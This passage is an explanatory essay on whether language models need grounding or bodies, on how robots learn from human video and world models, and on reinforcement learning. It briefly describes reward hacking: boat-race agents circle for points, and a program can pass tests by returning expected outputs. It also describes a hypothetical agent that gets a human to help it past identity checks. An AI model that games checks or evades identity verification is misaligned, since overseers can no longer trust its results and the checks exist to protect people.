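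Newer models do much better on ratings. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) tested 21 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 751 nouns and 14 scales. Larger models did better, and the best reached an average correlation of 0.76 with human ratings, against an estimated ceiling of 0.87 for agreement between groups of people. In the two small models examined in more detail, the sensory scales were still the weakest.

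Their other test gave a very different result. They asked models to list four properties or situations that come to mind for each of 293 abstract words, such as "justice", as psychologists had earlier asked people to do. They then sorted the answers into sensory and motor experience, inner states and emotion, social content, and verbal association. For each category, they measured whether models used it for the same words as people did. The best model's average correlation was 0.38, against an estimated human ceiling of 0.97. Models produced more verbal associations and fewer emotions than people did. Larger models did no better, and training on images did not close the gap.

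I think the lack of a body explains part of this gap. But models that had only been pretrained were moderately closer to people, so some of the gap comes from how companies turn a text predictor into an assistant. The ratings also show that models can provide much of the information when asked. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* cites a study in which a little further training on human sensory ratings substantially improved a model's performance, which would be surprising if the model had learned nothing relevant from text.

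Qiu (2025) goes further, reporting that models trained only to predict language organize concepts much as people do, matching both human judgments and patterns of brain activity. This is compatible with Xu's results, since a model can get the overall arrangement of concepts about right and still do poorly on smell or on what people do with their feet.

### What blind people know about colour

John Locke thought that a person born blind could learn that marigolds are "yellow" but could never really understand colour. People born blind are a better test of this claim than AI models, because we already agree that they understand language.

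Marina Bedny's team at Johns Hopkins University asked 20 blind and 20 sighted adults about the colours of objects. The blind participants were less likely to know that bananas are yellow, but they understood as well as sighted people that two bananas are likely to be the same colour, and why (National Eye Institute, 2021). Both groups judged that natural things vary less in colour than manufactured things such as cars, and they extended this to objects they had never heard of. So the blind participants had something like a theory of what colour is for and where it comes from, not just a list of word pairs.

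Other studies find the same mixture of knowledge and gaps. *Consensus Paper*, a review of research on abstract concepts, reports that many blind people know that red is closer to orange than to green and that colours form a circle. *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* (Barilari, de Heering and colleagues, 2018) found that early blind people, like sighted people, judge red to be "heavier" than yellow, although less strongly. However, *Entropy in Semantic Memory Navigation in Blind and Sighted Individuals* (2026) reports that blind people differ more from one another than sighted people do when sorting colours into categories. It also describes an experiment in which sighted people, but not blind people, used colour without being told to when judging how similar fruits and vegetables were.

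This is similar to the models' results. Chlapanis and colleagues found that models could rate sensory and emotional qualities on request but often didn't mention them for the same words that people did. Language can apparently teach learners facts about a sense they lack without making that sense a routine part of how they think.

*A Hierarchical Energy-Based Model for Multimodal Cognition* (2026) reports that blind children use "look", "see" and colour words appropriately from an early age, and that their grammar develops on the same timeline as that of sighted children. Their timing varies, though, and they learn fewer words for things that people see but never touch, such as the moon. Their families don't seem to talk to them in a systematically different way, so they probably learn from ordinary conversation and their other senses.

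Blind people's other senses limit the comparison with AI. A blind child has hands, hears where sounds come from, and can learn that colour is a property of surfaces partly because she has felt surfaces. Colour knowledge in blind people shows that language can fill in one missing sense for a learner with several others, but not that it could do the same for a learner with none. It is also evidence against the idea that each concept needs its own sensory experience, which is the version of the grounding argument that would count most against text-trained models.

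### Grounding without a body

Grounding and embodiment need not go together. In *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) argue that only grounding is necessary for intelligence. They define grounding as giving symbols consistent, causal values based on things outside the symbols, and embodiment as presence in physical space. They treat an agent as intelligent if it has four properties, and they discuss each one.

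*Motivation* requires an agent to rank some states of the world as better than others. A system that only predicts symbols has no such ranking, so it must come from outside the system. Ma and Narayanan accept that living things get this ranking from the need to survive, but they regard survival as "just a difficult and long-spanning goal" and think a sufficiently rich digital environment could replace it.

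*Prediction* needs neither grounding nor a body, they say, and language models prove it.

They argue that *understanding causes* requires the agent to act and see what changes. This is the barometer argument again, and they point out that language models improve when given tools. The claim is probably too strong, since a reader can learn many causes from other people's reports. It is more convincing for causes that nobody has yet written about.

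*Learning from experience* requires a way to value outcomes and a way to get better ones. The paper cites reinforcement learning systems that surpassed people at chess and Go without bodies, but these games have exact rules and a clear winner, which most of life lacks. Its definition also allows an agent to learn by changing things outside itself, so a model with fixed weights that saves useful notes would qualify.

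The paper describes a hypothetical agent on a server that has to make money online. It writes its own tools, keeps files as its memory, sells code fixes, and asks a cooperative human to get it past identity checks. Software agents in 2026 already do much of this, so I think the claim that interaction is enough without a body is quite plausible for work done on a computer.

Ma and Narayanan's conclusion depends on how they define intelligence. They collected five published definitions and chose four properties that they think satisfy all of them. None of the four mentions the physical world. They answer the objection that physical intuition needs a body by saying that intelligence is mastery of one's own environment, so an agent whose environment is digital doesn't need physical intuition. That definition makes it almost certain that a body will be unnecessary. But one of their five sources,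 by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals "in a wide range of environments". If that range includes kitchens and building sites, an agent that understands only websites has a serious gap. Ma and Narayanan acknowledge that other definitions could change their conclusion.

The claim that grounding is required has a separate problem. The paper counts human ratings of a model's answers as a source of grounding, and nearly every commercial chatbot has been trained on such ratings. If that is enough, current models already meet the requirement, and it can't explain what they lack. If it isn't enough, the paper needs to say how much more is needed. The paper also leaves open whether text alone can ground meaning, because it holds that its argument works either way.

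As a fallback, they argue that an agent could learn physical intuition from images and sound, as some AI systems have learned about gravity from video. They concede that this would be extremely inefficient and that experience through a body "may be the only tractable way". This largely accepts that a body is useful, because plumbers, nurses and cooks rely on physical intuition all day. The paper also predicts that artificial intelligence will arise first in embodied systems, because a consistent simulated world is hard to build. That already looks wrong for mathematics and programming. A proof checker, for example, is a perfectly consistent environment and was much easier to build than a simulated kitchen would be.

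## Teaching robots and building predictive models of the physical world

The learning gap matters most in practice in robotics, because robots have far less recorded experience to learn from than language models have text. *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) cites an estimate of about 300 trillion tokens of good, accessible text, and notes that there is no equivalent public stock of data for robotics, such as recordings of hands gripping, pushing and dropping things. Most robotics laboratories therefore pay people to make recordings and train robots to copy them. Some also train models to predict the effects of actions, so that a robot can compare actions before it moves.

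### From an instruction to a movement

A vision-language-action model, or VLA, takes in camera images, an instruction such as "put the red spoon in the drawer" and the current position of the robot's joints, and outputs motor commands. Developers usually start from a model already trained on images and text, so the robot doesn't have to learn what a spoon is. They then attach a smaller network, the action expert, which produces the movement. In Physical Intelligence's π0.7, the image-and-text model has 4 billion weights and the action expert has 860 million, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*.

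Ye, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *GigaBrain-0.7*, explain how an action expert learns. It outputs a chunk, meaning a short sequence of upcoming commands. In training, the software takes a chunk $a$ from a recording, draws random noise $\epsilon$ of the same size, and mixes the two:

$$a^{\tau} = \tau a + (1-\tau)\,\epsilon, \qquad 0 \le \tau \le 1$$

The network receives the mixture, the images and the instruction, and has to predict $a - \epsilon$, the direction from the noise to the recorded movement. To control a robot, the network starts from pure noise and follows its predicted direction in small steps until it reaches a movement. This method, called flow matching, avoids a problem with predicting the average of the recordings. If half the people reached around a cup on the left and half on the right, the average movement goes straight through the cup, whereas flow matching produces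 a movement around one side or the other.

The robot carries out part of the chunk and then takes new images. The model in Ma, Li and colleagues' (2026) *Open-HumanWAM* plans 32 steps, performs 24 of them, and plans again from the new images.

Ye and colleagues also found that a bigger vision-language part didn't reliably help. A version with 8.5 billion total weights succeeded slightly more often at picking fruit than one with 3.5 billion (92% against 88%), but it never folded a shirt, which the smaller one did in 30% of attempts. The versions came from different model families and used different image resolutions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

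### Where the recordings come from

Ye and colleagues trained GigaBrain-0.7 on 37,257 hours of movement from all the usual sources. A little over half came from real robots. Such recordings are often made by teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot through a task while software logs data from its cameras and joints. The data fits the robot perfectly, but Potter points out that every hour of recording requires a robot and a person. The person often can't feel what the gripper is touching, and only some of the recordings are usable.

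Another 22% came from people doing tasks with a handheld, robot-style gripper fitted with a camera, with no robot present. Xiaomi Robotics' *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* describes a VLA trained on more than 100,000 hours of such recordings. About 8% of GigaBrain's hours were first-person video of people working with their own hands. When the researchers added equal amounts of handheld or first-person recordings to 3,000 hours of robot data, each addition helped, and the two together helped most.

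Simulation supplied only 4%. Another 11% was synthetic video, made by using a world model to change the scenery in real recordings. Simulators are cheap to run but get some physics wrong. The newsletter post *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames* summarises a test called GAUGE, which compared three physics engines with measurements of real objects. None was accurate in every case, and the largest errors were in sudden impacts, fast-moving cloth and squashy objects, all of which are common in a kitchen.

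The last step is to train on the robot's own attempts. Ye and colleagues let the trained robot work, have a person take over when it struggles, and train it on those corrections and on its own successes and failures.

### Learning from videos of people

Video of people is the cheapest source of training data, but it is hard to use. The camera is on a person's head instead of a robot, human arms have different proportions from robot arms, and most robots have a two-fingered gripper instead of a hand. The video also contains no motor commands.

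Ma and colleagues' solution is to describe people and robots with the same 16 numbers, eight for each hand. Three give the position of the wrist, four give the direction it is turned, and one gives how far open the hand is. For the last, they use the distance $d$ between the tips of the thumb and index finger:

$$g = \frac{d - d_{\text{closed}}}{d_{\text{open}} - d_{\text{closed}}}$$

They cap the result so that 0 means closed and 1 means open, and a person's pinch becomes a command to close the gripper. They measure positions relative to the camera, so "a little left of the centre of view" means the same thing for the person and the robot. They drop clips with hands out of frame, jumpy tracking or long pauses, which cut their collection from 104,000 hours to 50,000.

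The researchers tested these steps by training two models on the same 1,000 hours from four sources, one with aligned positions and one with each source's original numbers. They then gave both models the same robot demonstrations and tested them in simulated scenes with random clutter, lighting and backgrounds. The aligned model succeeded 26.4% of the time and the other 18.0%. In another comparison, learning only to predict the video taught a model little about what to do. It succeeded 3.6% of the time in those scenes, while a model that also learned hand movements for half of the same footage succeeded 16.3% of the time.

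Some skills transfer better than others from humans to robots. In *EgoStudy*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) kept the robot data fixed and increased the human data from 1% to 100% of about 1,850 hours. Errors in predicting where a robot's wrists should go fell by 10% to 20%, depending on the model and robot, but errors in wrist rotation and fingertip position did not fall consistently. The researchers suspect this is because human and robot hands differ too much and software tracks fingers in video too inaccurately.

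Ai, Christensen and Su (2026) raise a deeper problem in *Intelligence Across Embodiments*. Matching hand positions assumes that the robot can do the job with the same motion as the person. Someone might unfold a shirt by shaking it, but a robot that can't move fast enough has to unfold it one part at a time. Converting coordinates won't find that alternative, so the robot has to understand what the shaking was for. Ai and colleagues want models to learn how actions correspond across bodies from experience with many robots, and they regard correspondences designed by people as a short-term gain.

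### How much more data helps

In one of the largest controlled tests, Ma and colleagues trained the same type of model on between 100 and 50,000 hours of human video. They then trained each copy on the same 50 demonstrations per task for a simulated two-armed robot, all set in one plain scene. In that scene, the better of their two designs succeeded in 87% to 89% of attempts, however much video it had seen. When the scenes were randomised, success rose from 7.7% with no human video to 21.5% with 100 hours and 42.9% with 50,000. So the video mainly helped the robot cope with unfamiliar surroundings.

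The results fit a simple scaling law, where $SR$ is the success rate and $H$ is the number of hours:

$$SR = a + b \log_{10} H$$

Each tenfold increase in video adds $b$ percentage points, where $b$ was about 10 in randomised scenes for the weaker design and about 8 for the better one. At 8 points per tenfold increase, going from 43% to 90% would take nearly a million times as much video. Better methods brought gains without such an increase. The same 50,000 hours gave 69% after the researchers improved the later stages of training. A model trained on both human and robot recordings, and given a picture of the desired result, reached 85%.

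The variety of the data matters as well as the quantity. The researchers built two series of data collections. In one, the number of tasks grew with the hours, from 62 tasks in 100 hours to 2,288 in 5,000. In the other, every collection covered all 2,288 tasks. Performance rose more steeply in the first series, and the researchers conclude that developers should scale variety and hours together. But both series end at the same 5,000-hour collection, so the first rose more steeply mostly because its smaller collections, which covered fewer tasks, performed worse. A developer who can collect only 100 hours should spread them over as many tasks as possible.

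Ma and colleagues' model did better in randomised scenes after training on 1,000 hours of human video than after training on 5,000 hours of robot recordings (25.9% against 22.4%), probably because people's homes and workplaces are more varied than robot laboratories. Most of the robot recordings also came from different types of robot than the one tested.

Other groups report similar trends. *HumanScale* (2026) found that errors in predicting a real robot's movements followed a logarithmic law up to 5,000 hours. *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026) found that success on four real tasks rose at every step up to 7,831 hours. Yuan and colleagues' gains in task success were smaller, from 38.3% to 43.8% for their VLA. With 240 trials at each level, that difference could easily be due to chance.

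Dyna Robotics has used the most human video, a million hours. *ZEGO* (2026) reports that, with the later robot training kept fixed, average performance on 14 physical tasks rose from 20% with 1,000 hours of video to 28% with 10,000, 45% with 100,000 and 53% with a million. Performance on one task, turning a key in a lockbox, stayed at 0% up to 100,000 hours and reached 90% with a million.

Ye and colleagues saw a similar contrast as they gave GigaBrain more robot data. Fruit handling improved fairly smoothly, while folding a jumble of clothes depended much more sharply on the amount of data. They call this the emergence of new capabilities, but the way errors compound over many steps may explain much of it. If a robot gets each step right with probability $p$, it finishes a task of $n$ steps with probability $p^n$. Raising $p$ from 0.8 to 0.95 increases success on a one-step task from 80%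 to 95%, and on a twenty-step task from about 1% to 36%. Folding is a long chain of grasps in which one mistake can spoil the rest, so a steady gain in skill can look sudden. Inserting a key is similar, because better aim makes no difference until it is good enough to get the key into the lock.

A million hours of video is about 60 times as long as a four-year-old has been awake. That ratio is much smaller than the roughly 100,000 for language, but it understates how much more experience the robots needed than a child does. The video shows people doing useful things with their hands, which is only part of a child's day, and Dyna's robots still needed demonstrations of their own.

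### What robots can do unaided

Robots already do some repetitive manual work commercially. Dyna Robotics (2026) reports that its robots work in hotels, restaurants and laundromats. The company compared DYNA-2, the model trained on a million hours, with its previous model. Both completed 99.9% of tasks, but at a customer's site where neither had trained, 87% of DYNA-2's work passed inspection, against 46% for the older model. The new model's advantage was in the quality of its work, which a completion rate may not show.

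Robots can also attempt tasks nobody trained them for. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) describes a model that recombines skills to use unfamiliar kitchen appliances. The model also folded laundry on a new robot for which the company had no folding data. *Gen1.5 模型带来重要进展* (Li, 2026) describes a test of the GEN-1.5 model in which researchers taught a robot to sweep blocks into a bowl with a brush, then swapped the brush for a banana. The robot laid the banana sideways against the table and swept with it. Google DeepMind's July release added whole-body control and teamwork between robots (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). Its successor, announced in November, is meant to be more dexterous and reliable (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*).

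Robots still fail more often than not at tasks they haven't been trained on. On 20 real tasks with no task-specific training, Ma and colleagues' robot succeeded 20.0% of the time after learning from 14,600 hours of robot data, and 30.5% after the researchers added 45,900 hours of human video. On RoboDojo, a simulated benchmark that includes precise, long and memory-dependent tasks, the best of the 14 models they compared completed 18%, although newer systems do better.

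General-purpose models now compete with specialised ones at controlling robots. Kyle Vedder, in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can control robots on basic tasks without being trained for them. In *Teach and Grow*, Nie, Liu and Wang (2026) gave the same model software tools for grasping, measuring and moving, and a few successful demonstrations. The model wrote reusable skills from the demonstrations and checked the result after each step. With its weights fixed, it succeeded in 99.9% of attempts on a standard set of simulated tasks, and in 92.4% when the researchers varied the conditions. Without demonstrations it could still complete tasks, but not reliably enough for the researchers to keep the behaviour as a skill.

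### Will robots follow the path of language models?

Vedder, writing in November 2026, thinks they will. He places robotics between two stages that language models went through, first imitating whatever data was available and then imitating well-chosen examples. But he doesn't think imitation will be enough, because a robot that has only copied people is unreliable and people can't correct it by hand on every new task. He proposes building simulated copies of real scenes, letting the robot practise in them by RL, and transferring the result to the real robot.

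In *Why General-Purpose Robots Cannot Be Pretrained*, based on a talk given in May 2026, Jun Jin argues that pretraining helps robots but can't be enough. A language model receives text in the same form whatever the topic, but a robot may face a different drawer handle, a worn gripper, new lighting or a person walking past, and any of these can turn a familiar task into one outside its training data. Jin says such changes are normal and can't all be covered in advance, because the world is far larger than any robot's memory. Training a model separately for each customer doesn't solve the problem either, since it takes a team of engineers every time. Jin concludes that robots have to keep learning from experience after deployment.

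The two agree that copying people isn't enough, but they disagree about whether practice before release can prepare a robot for conditions it hasn't met. Ma and colleagues trained a physical robot on four tasks, including towel folding, and then changed the tablecloth and the lighting. Without pretraining on human video, the robot's success rate fell from 57.5% to 2.5%, which is the fragility Jin describes. With 50,000 hours of video, it fell only from 87.5% to 67.5%. Pretraining prevented most of the drop, but a new tablecloth is a mild change compared with a new gripper or a crowded room, and there were only ten trials per task in each condition.

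Jin also said in May that the case for scaling was much weaker in robotics than in language. That was fair then, but results from Dyna and from Ma and colleagues have since strengthened the case for scaling in robotics. Vedder's plan also has a weakness, because simulators are least accurate for cloth and sudden contact. The evidence so far suggests that Vedder will be right about robots in fairly predictable places, such as laundries and warehouses, and that Jin's objection will hold longer in private homes. Nobody has tested either forecast at close to the scale of language models.

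### Predicting before acting

NVIDIA's *Pretrained to Imagine, Fine-Tuned to Act* explains that a world model predicts the future, whereas a policy chooses the robot's action. Using a world model to control a robot takes three steps.

The robot first encodes the scene. A network $E$ turns the camera image $x_t$ into a list of numbers $z_t$ that describes the situation. A second network $P$ then predicts how the description will change if the robot takes action $a_t$:

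$$z_t = E(x_t), \qquad \hat{z}_{t+1} = P(z_t, a_t)$$

Finally, the robot plans. The user supplies a picture of the goal, such as the cup on the shelf, and the software searches for the sequence of actions whose predicted end is closest to it:

$$\min_{a_1,\dots,a_H} \; \lVert \hat{z}_{H} - E(x_{\text{goal}}) \rVert$$

A common method is to try hundreds of random action sequences inside the model, keep the best few, try variations on those, and repeat. The robot then carries out the first action of the best sequence, observes the result, and plans again. Because the model can evaluate any action, the robot isn't limited to movements that somebody demonstrated. But good plans depend on accurate predictions, and errors grow the further ahead the model predicts.

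Many recent systems combine both approaches in a world-action model, which predicts future video and the robot's actions together. Ma and colleagues tested whether the prediction matters using one such model, which can either act directly on the current image or generate the future video first. With the same weights, it succeeded in 73.4% of attempts in the familiar scene when acting directly and 82.0% when it generated the video first. Ye and colleagues found something similar on physical robots. When they gave GigaBrain a predicted picture of the next subgoal and an estimate of whether it was making progress, its success rate at wrapping gifts rose from 0% to 80%.

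Prediction can also make a new robot quicker to train. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026) reports that its model adapted to a different robot after 30 minutes of recorded play. *DreamDojo* (2026) trained a world model on 44,000 hours of human video. The video has no action labels, so the system infers a compact code for what changed between frames and uses it as the action.

### Pixels or abstractions

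Most of these systems started out as video generators, so they learn to predict what the camera will see. LeCun's complaint about unpredictable detail applies to them. To draw a full coffee cup on a moving tray, a model must get every ripple and reflection right, but a robot only needs to know that the cup is full and close to the edge.

LeCun's alternative is the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, or JEPA, which hides part of a video and predicts an encoded description of the missing part rather than its pixels. If the encoder gave every scene the same description, the predictions would be perfect but useless. To help prevent this, V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in 2025, used a slowly updated copy of the encoder to produce the target descriptions.

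Meta trained V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of unlabeled internet video. The researchers then froze its encoder and trained a predictor on 62 hours of robot recordings to learn the effects of a robot's actions. They used the model to control robot arms in two laboratories that had supplied none of the recordings, giving it a picture of each goal. The arms picked up and placed unfamiliar objects in 65% to 80% of attempts. Planning one action took about 16 seconds, compared with about four minutes for a video generator the researchers also tested.

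This is a good result for so little robot data, and it supports the idea that a model can learn by watching before it learns to act. It doesn't show that abstract prediction is better in general, because the tasks were short and Dyna achieved a much wider range of skills with a similar amount of video and a model built on a video generator. In the most direct comparison, which Yuan and colleagues cite, robots learned two-handed tasks better from human video when the model predicted visual features or 3D motion instead of pixels. The two approaches also overlap, because many video generators predict a compressed version of each frame and then convert it to pixels.

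Results for JEPA models can depend heavily on the test. According to the newsletter post on Dyna, an independent team rebuilt LeWorldModel, a small JEPA model that LeCun helped create. When the team tested the developers' own weights with two procedures the developers had published, the planning scores were 84% and 14%. Changing only how the test constructed the goal lowered the score to 8%.

Pixel predictors have problems too. The same newsletter reports that six video models produced motion of roughly the right form but got accelerations and transfers of momentum wrong. World Labs, which builds such models, has said that its own system and Google's Genie 3 show "what a viewer would see, not what is", Transformer reports. Today's world models handle only short, specific tasks. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, which has raised over $1 billion without any plans for revenue, wants to build world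 models that predict the effects of actions beyond the physical world, so that software could plan a product launch as well as a robot's grasp.

### World models inside language models

If a text predictor already builds an internal model of the world, there is less need to train a separate world model. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues looked for an internal model in a small GPT-style network. They trained it to predict the next move in the board game Othello from lists of moves, without showing it the board or telling it the rules. Simple classifiers trained on the network's internal activity could reconstruct which squares were occupied and by which player. When the researchers altered that activity to represent a different board, the network's predicted moves changed to match. So the network was using its internal representation of the board to predict moves.

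In 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues got a less encouraging result with taxi routes. They trained a similar model on turn-by-turn directions through New York City until nearly every turn it proposed was legal. But when they reconstructed the street map that its answers implied, it included streets that don't exist, some at physically impossible angles. Closing 1% of the streets, which a person with a correct map would go around, cut the model's accuracy from nearly 100% to about 67%.

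In a third study, Vafa and colleagues (2025) trained a model that learned to predict planets' orbits accurately. When they adapted it to predict the forces on the planets, the formula that best fitted its answers was not Newton's law of gravity, and the formula changed with the sample of solar systems. The model had apparently learned separate shortcuts for predicting orbits rather than a single law.

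These experiments used small models trained on one kind of sequence, so they don't establish what a frontier model contains. They do show that accurate prediction is weak evidence of a coherent internal model, and that changing the conditions is a better test. Variety in the training data also seems to matter. In Vafa's 2024 work, models trained on random Othello moves recovered the game's structure better than models trained on expert games, probably because experts avoid most legal moves.

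According to Vedder, OpenAI pretrained GPT-6 Astra on first-person human video and recordings of teleoperated robots as well as text, and it was the first publicly released model of its kind to learn from both the video and the robot recordings. Its ability to control a robot is therefore better evidence for adding new kinds of data to a next-token predictor than for getting a world model by scaling up text.

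## Learning by trial and error

Children may pick up a word from a few examples, but they learn to walk through a great deal of practice and many falls. In a 2012 study, the psychologist Karen Adolph and her colleagues watched toddlers at play and counted about 2,400 steps and 17 falls an hour. At that rate, six hours of play a day comes to some 14,000 steps and 100 falls, and more than a million steps in three months.

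A child learns from a fall because they expected to stay upright. Trial and error works by comparing what happened with what the learner expected, and reinforcement learning (RL) makes this comparison mathematically.

### How a mistake changes a prediction

An RL system looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected return, $J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right]$, which is the discounted sum of rewards averaged over many attempts. Nobody knows the full return until the end, so a learner that waits for it learns slowly. It can learn sooner by keeping an estimate, $V(s)$, of the return it expects from each situation $s$. Suppose it acts, receives a reward $r$ and ends up in a new situation $s'$. It now has better information about what the old situation was worth, namely the reward it just got plus the discounted value of where it is now. The gap between this and its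 old estimate is the temporal-difference error:

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

The learner then moves the old estimate a small way towards the new one, by a fraction $\alpha$ called the learning rate:

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha \delta$$

A toddler lets go of the coffee table and takes a step that brings her within reach of her father. The step earns no reward, so $r = 0$. She values standing within reach of him at 1 and had valued standing at the table at 0.5. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the error is $0 + 0.9 \times 1 - 0.5 = 0.4$. With a learning rate of 0.1, the value of standing at the table rises from 0.5 to 0.54.

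If the same step keeps working, the value rises gradually towards 0.9, where the error is zero and learning stops. If she falls instead, she ends up in a situation worth 0, so the error is −0.5 and the value drops to 0.45. Either way, she learns about the table before she reaches her father. Situations that lead to the table later gain value from it, so the effect of a reward spreads backwards one step at a time. Many systems also use the error to change behaviour directly, by making an action more likely when a positive error follows it.

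Rich Sutton and Andrew Barto worked out this method in the 1980s, years before anyone realised that the brain's dopamine system appears to use it, as Transformer notes. In the 1990s the neuroscientist Wolfram Schultz recorded from dopamine neurons in monkeys. The neurons fired when the monkeys got juice unexpectedly. Once the monkeys had learned that a signal came before the juice, the neurons fired at the signal and no longer responded to the juice. If the juice didn't come, the neurons' firing dropped at the moment it was due. The responses to unexpected, expected and missing juice resemble a positive, a zero and a negative $\delta$.

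### What AlphaZero showed

Board games suit learning by trial and error because a computer can play them very quickly and the rules determine who won. AlphaZero's network takes in a board position and outputs a probability for each move and a predicted result, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, started the network with random weights and had AlphaZero play against itself. Before each move, the program ran 800 simulations of how the game might continue, favouring moves that the network rated highly or that the program had explored little. It then usually played the move it had tried most often.

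After each game, the training software knew the real result, $z$, and how often the search had tried each move, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$. It adjusted the weights $\theta$ to reduce this loss:

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The term $(z - v)^2$ penalises wrong predictions of the result. The term with $\log \mathbf{p}$ pulls the network's immediate choice towards the move that the search ranked highest after looking ahead, and the last term keeps the weights small. A better network improves the next search, which then gives the network better moves to copy.

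AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours, using about 5,000 of Google's specialised chips. Someone who played ten games a day for seventy years would play about 250,000. After four hours, AlphaZero was stronger than Stockfish, a champion program that relied on human grandmasters' knowledge of what makes a good position. In a 100-game match, AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none, although it examined 80,000 positions a second while Stockfish examined 70 million. It rediscovered the most popular human openings on its own.

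The same algorithm, AlphaZero, also beat the leading programs at shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), it was the first system to show that a game program could be both general and strong. But only the learning method was general. Silver and colleagues trained a separate copy for each game, and the copy that had mastered chess couldn't play shogi. They also gave each copy the complete rules, so it could work out exactly what a move would lead to.

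### Why it is harder outside games

Outside games, attempts are often slow or expensive. No company can launch a product 44 million times, and repeated falls damage a robot. A simulator helps, but only where it is accurate. Software is the big exception, since a program runs in seconds and thousands of copies of a model can practise at once.

Somebody also has to specify the reward. In OpenAI's early days, researchers trained agents on a boat-racing video game in which players score points by hitting targets along the course. Transformer describes how the agents drove in circles collecting the same points instead of finishing the race. Circling was a sound strategy for the reward they were given. Suppose finishing earns 100 points once, while each circle earns 5 and $\gamma$ is 0.99 per circle. Circling forever is then worth $5 / (1 - 0.99) = 500$ points, five times as much as finishing.

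An untrained agent that is rewarded only for finishing a task may never finish, and so never get any reward. Designers add points along the way to guide the learning, but the agent may then find a way to collect the points without doing the task. A toddler learning to walk has less of these problems because falling hurts, reaching her father feels good, and novelty seems to be rewarding in itself.

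Delay also makes it hard to tell which action earned the reward. A toddler who falls took the bad step about a second earlier, but a product's failure could come from any of a thousand decisions made over two years. Discounting can give such distant results almost no weight. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward 100 steps away counts for $0.9^{100}$, or about 0.00003 of its full value. With $\gamma = 0.99$ it counts for 0.37, but the return then also reflects everything else that happened in those 100 steps, so the learner needs many more attempts to tell which action mattered.

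### How frontier models learn from checked answers

Frontier models avoid some of these problems by practising on tasks that a computer can check, a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, describe this kind of training in detail. They started with a pretrained model with 8 billion weights and about 53,000 mathematics problems. Each round of training went like this:

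1. The software picked 48 problems and had the model try each one 16 times, for 768 attempts. In each attempt the model could write up to 12,288 tokens of reasoning before its solution.
2. A program checked the final answers and gave 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.
3. For each attempt, the software subtracted the model's average score on that problem. If 4 of the 16 attempts were right, the average was 0.25, so each right attempt got 0.75 and each wrong one got −0.25. This number is the attempt's advantage.
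4. The software changed the weights to make the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those in the other attempts less likely.
5. The copies of the model that generate attempts received the new weights, and the next round began.

Like the temporal-difference error, the advantage compares a result with an expectation. Here the expectation comes from the model's other attempts at the same problem rather than from a learned value.

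This assigns credit crudely, because every token in a successful attempt gets the same push, even those in a wrong turn that the model later corrected. It works over many attempts because useful steps appear more often in successes than in failures. If all 16 attempts at a problem fail, or all succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Khatri and colleagues left such problems out of the update, and permanently dropped any problem once the model was solving it 90% of the time. The model therefore learns only from problems near the limit of its ability, and engineers have to supply enough of them.

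The checker also has to be hard to exploit. A program can pass its tests without solving the problem, by recognising the test inputs and returning the expected outputs. This is the same kind of failure as in the boat example.

### What more compute buys, and whether it transfers

Khatri and colleagues found that gains from this kind of practice follow an S-curve. If $R_0$ is the model's pass rate at the start and $A$ is its ceiling, the pass rate after compute $C$ is:

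$$R_C = R_0 + (A - R_0) \times \frac{1}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

$C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half its eventual gain, and $B$ sets how steep the curve is. If $B$ were 1, the model would reach 75% of its gain at three times $C_{\text{mid}}$ and 90% at nine times. The researchers fitted the curve to the first half of a run and predicted the second half closely, up to 100,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics chip).

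The curve flattens, so more practice with the same model and the same problems eventually stops helping. However, more precise arithmetic in the network's output layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 in one comparison, and letting the model reason for longer raised it too. A larger model beat the 8-billion-weight one using a sixth of the RL compute. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) also found that larger models learned more from the same compute and data, though the advantage shrank as the models grew.

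The best recent evidence on agents that learn without any pretraining comes from a Google DeepMind paper, *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained agents on two video games, a space shooter and a survival game, and ranked them by which scored higher on the same levels. Each tenfold increase in compute added 241 points in the first game and 224 in the second on the Elo scale, which is used to rate chess players. An agent with that advantage wins about 80% of the time. The trend predicted results at up to 100 times more compute than in the experiments used to fit it. But the ordinary game score was much harder to predict, and in the survival game the best network size briefly shrank as compute grew. Zheng and colleagues therefore doubt that every environment has a scaling law.

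It's much less clear whether practice on checkable tasks helps with work that no program can check. Khatri and colleagues found that their gains carried over to a mathematics competition outside the training, but those answers can be checked too. Anthropic's Dario Amodei told Patel that the company sees steady gains from RL on many kinds of tasks and already sees "substantial generalization from things that verify to things that don't". He gave no figures, and he had a little doubt about work such as planning a Mars mission, making a discovery like CRISPR or writing a novel. Transformer is more sceptical, reporting that models still struggle in open-ended situations where it is hard to tell which action deserves a reward.

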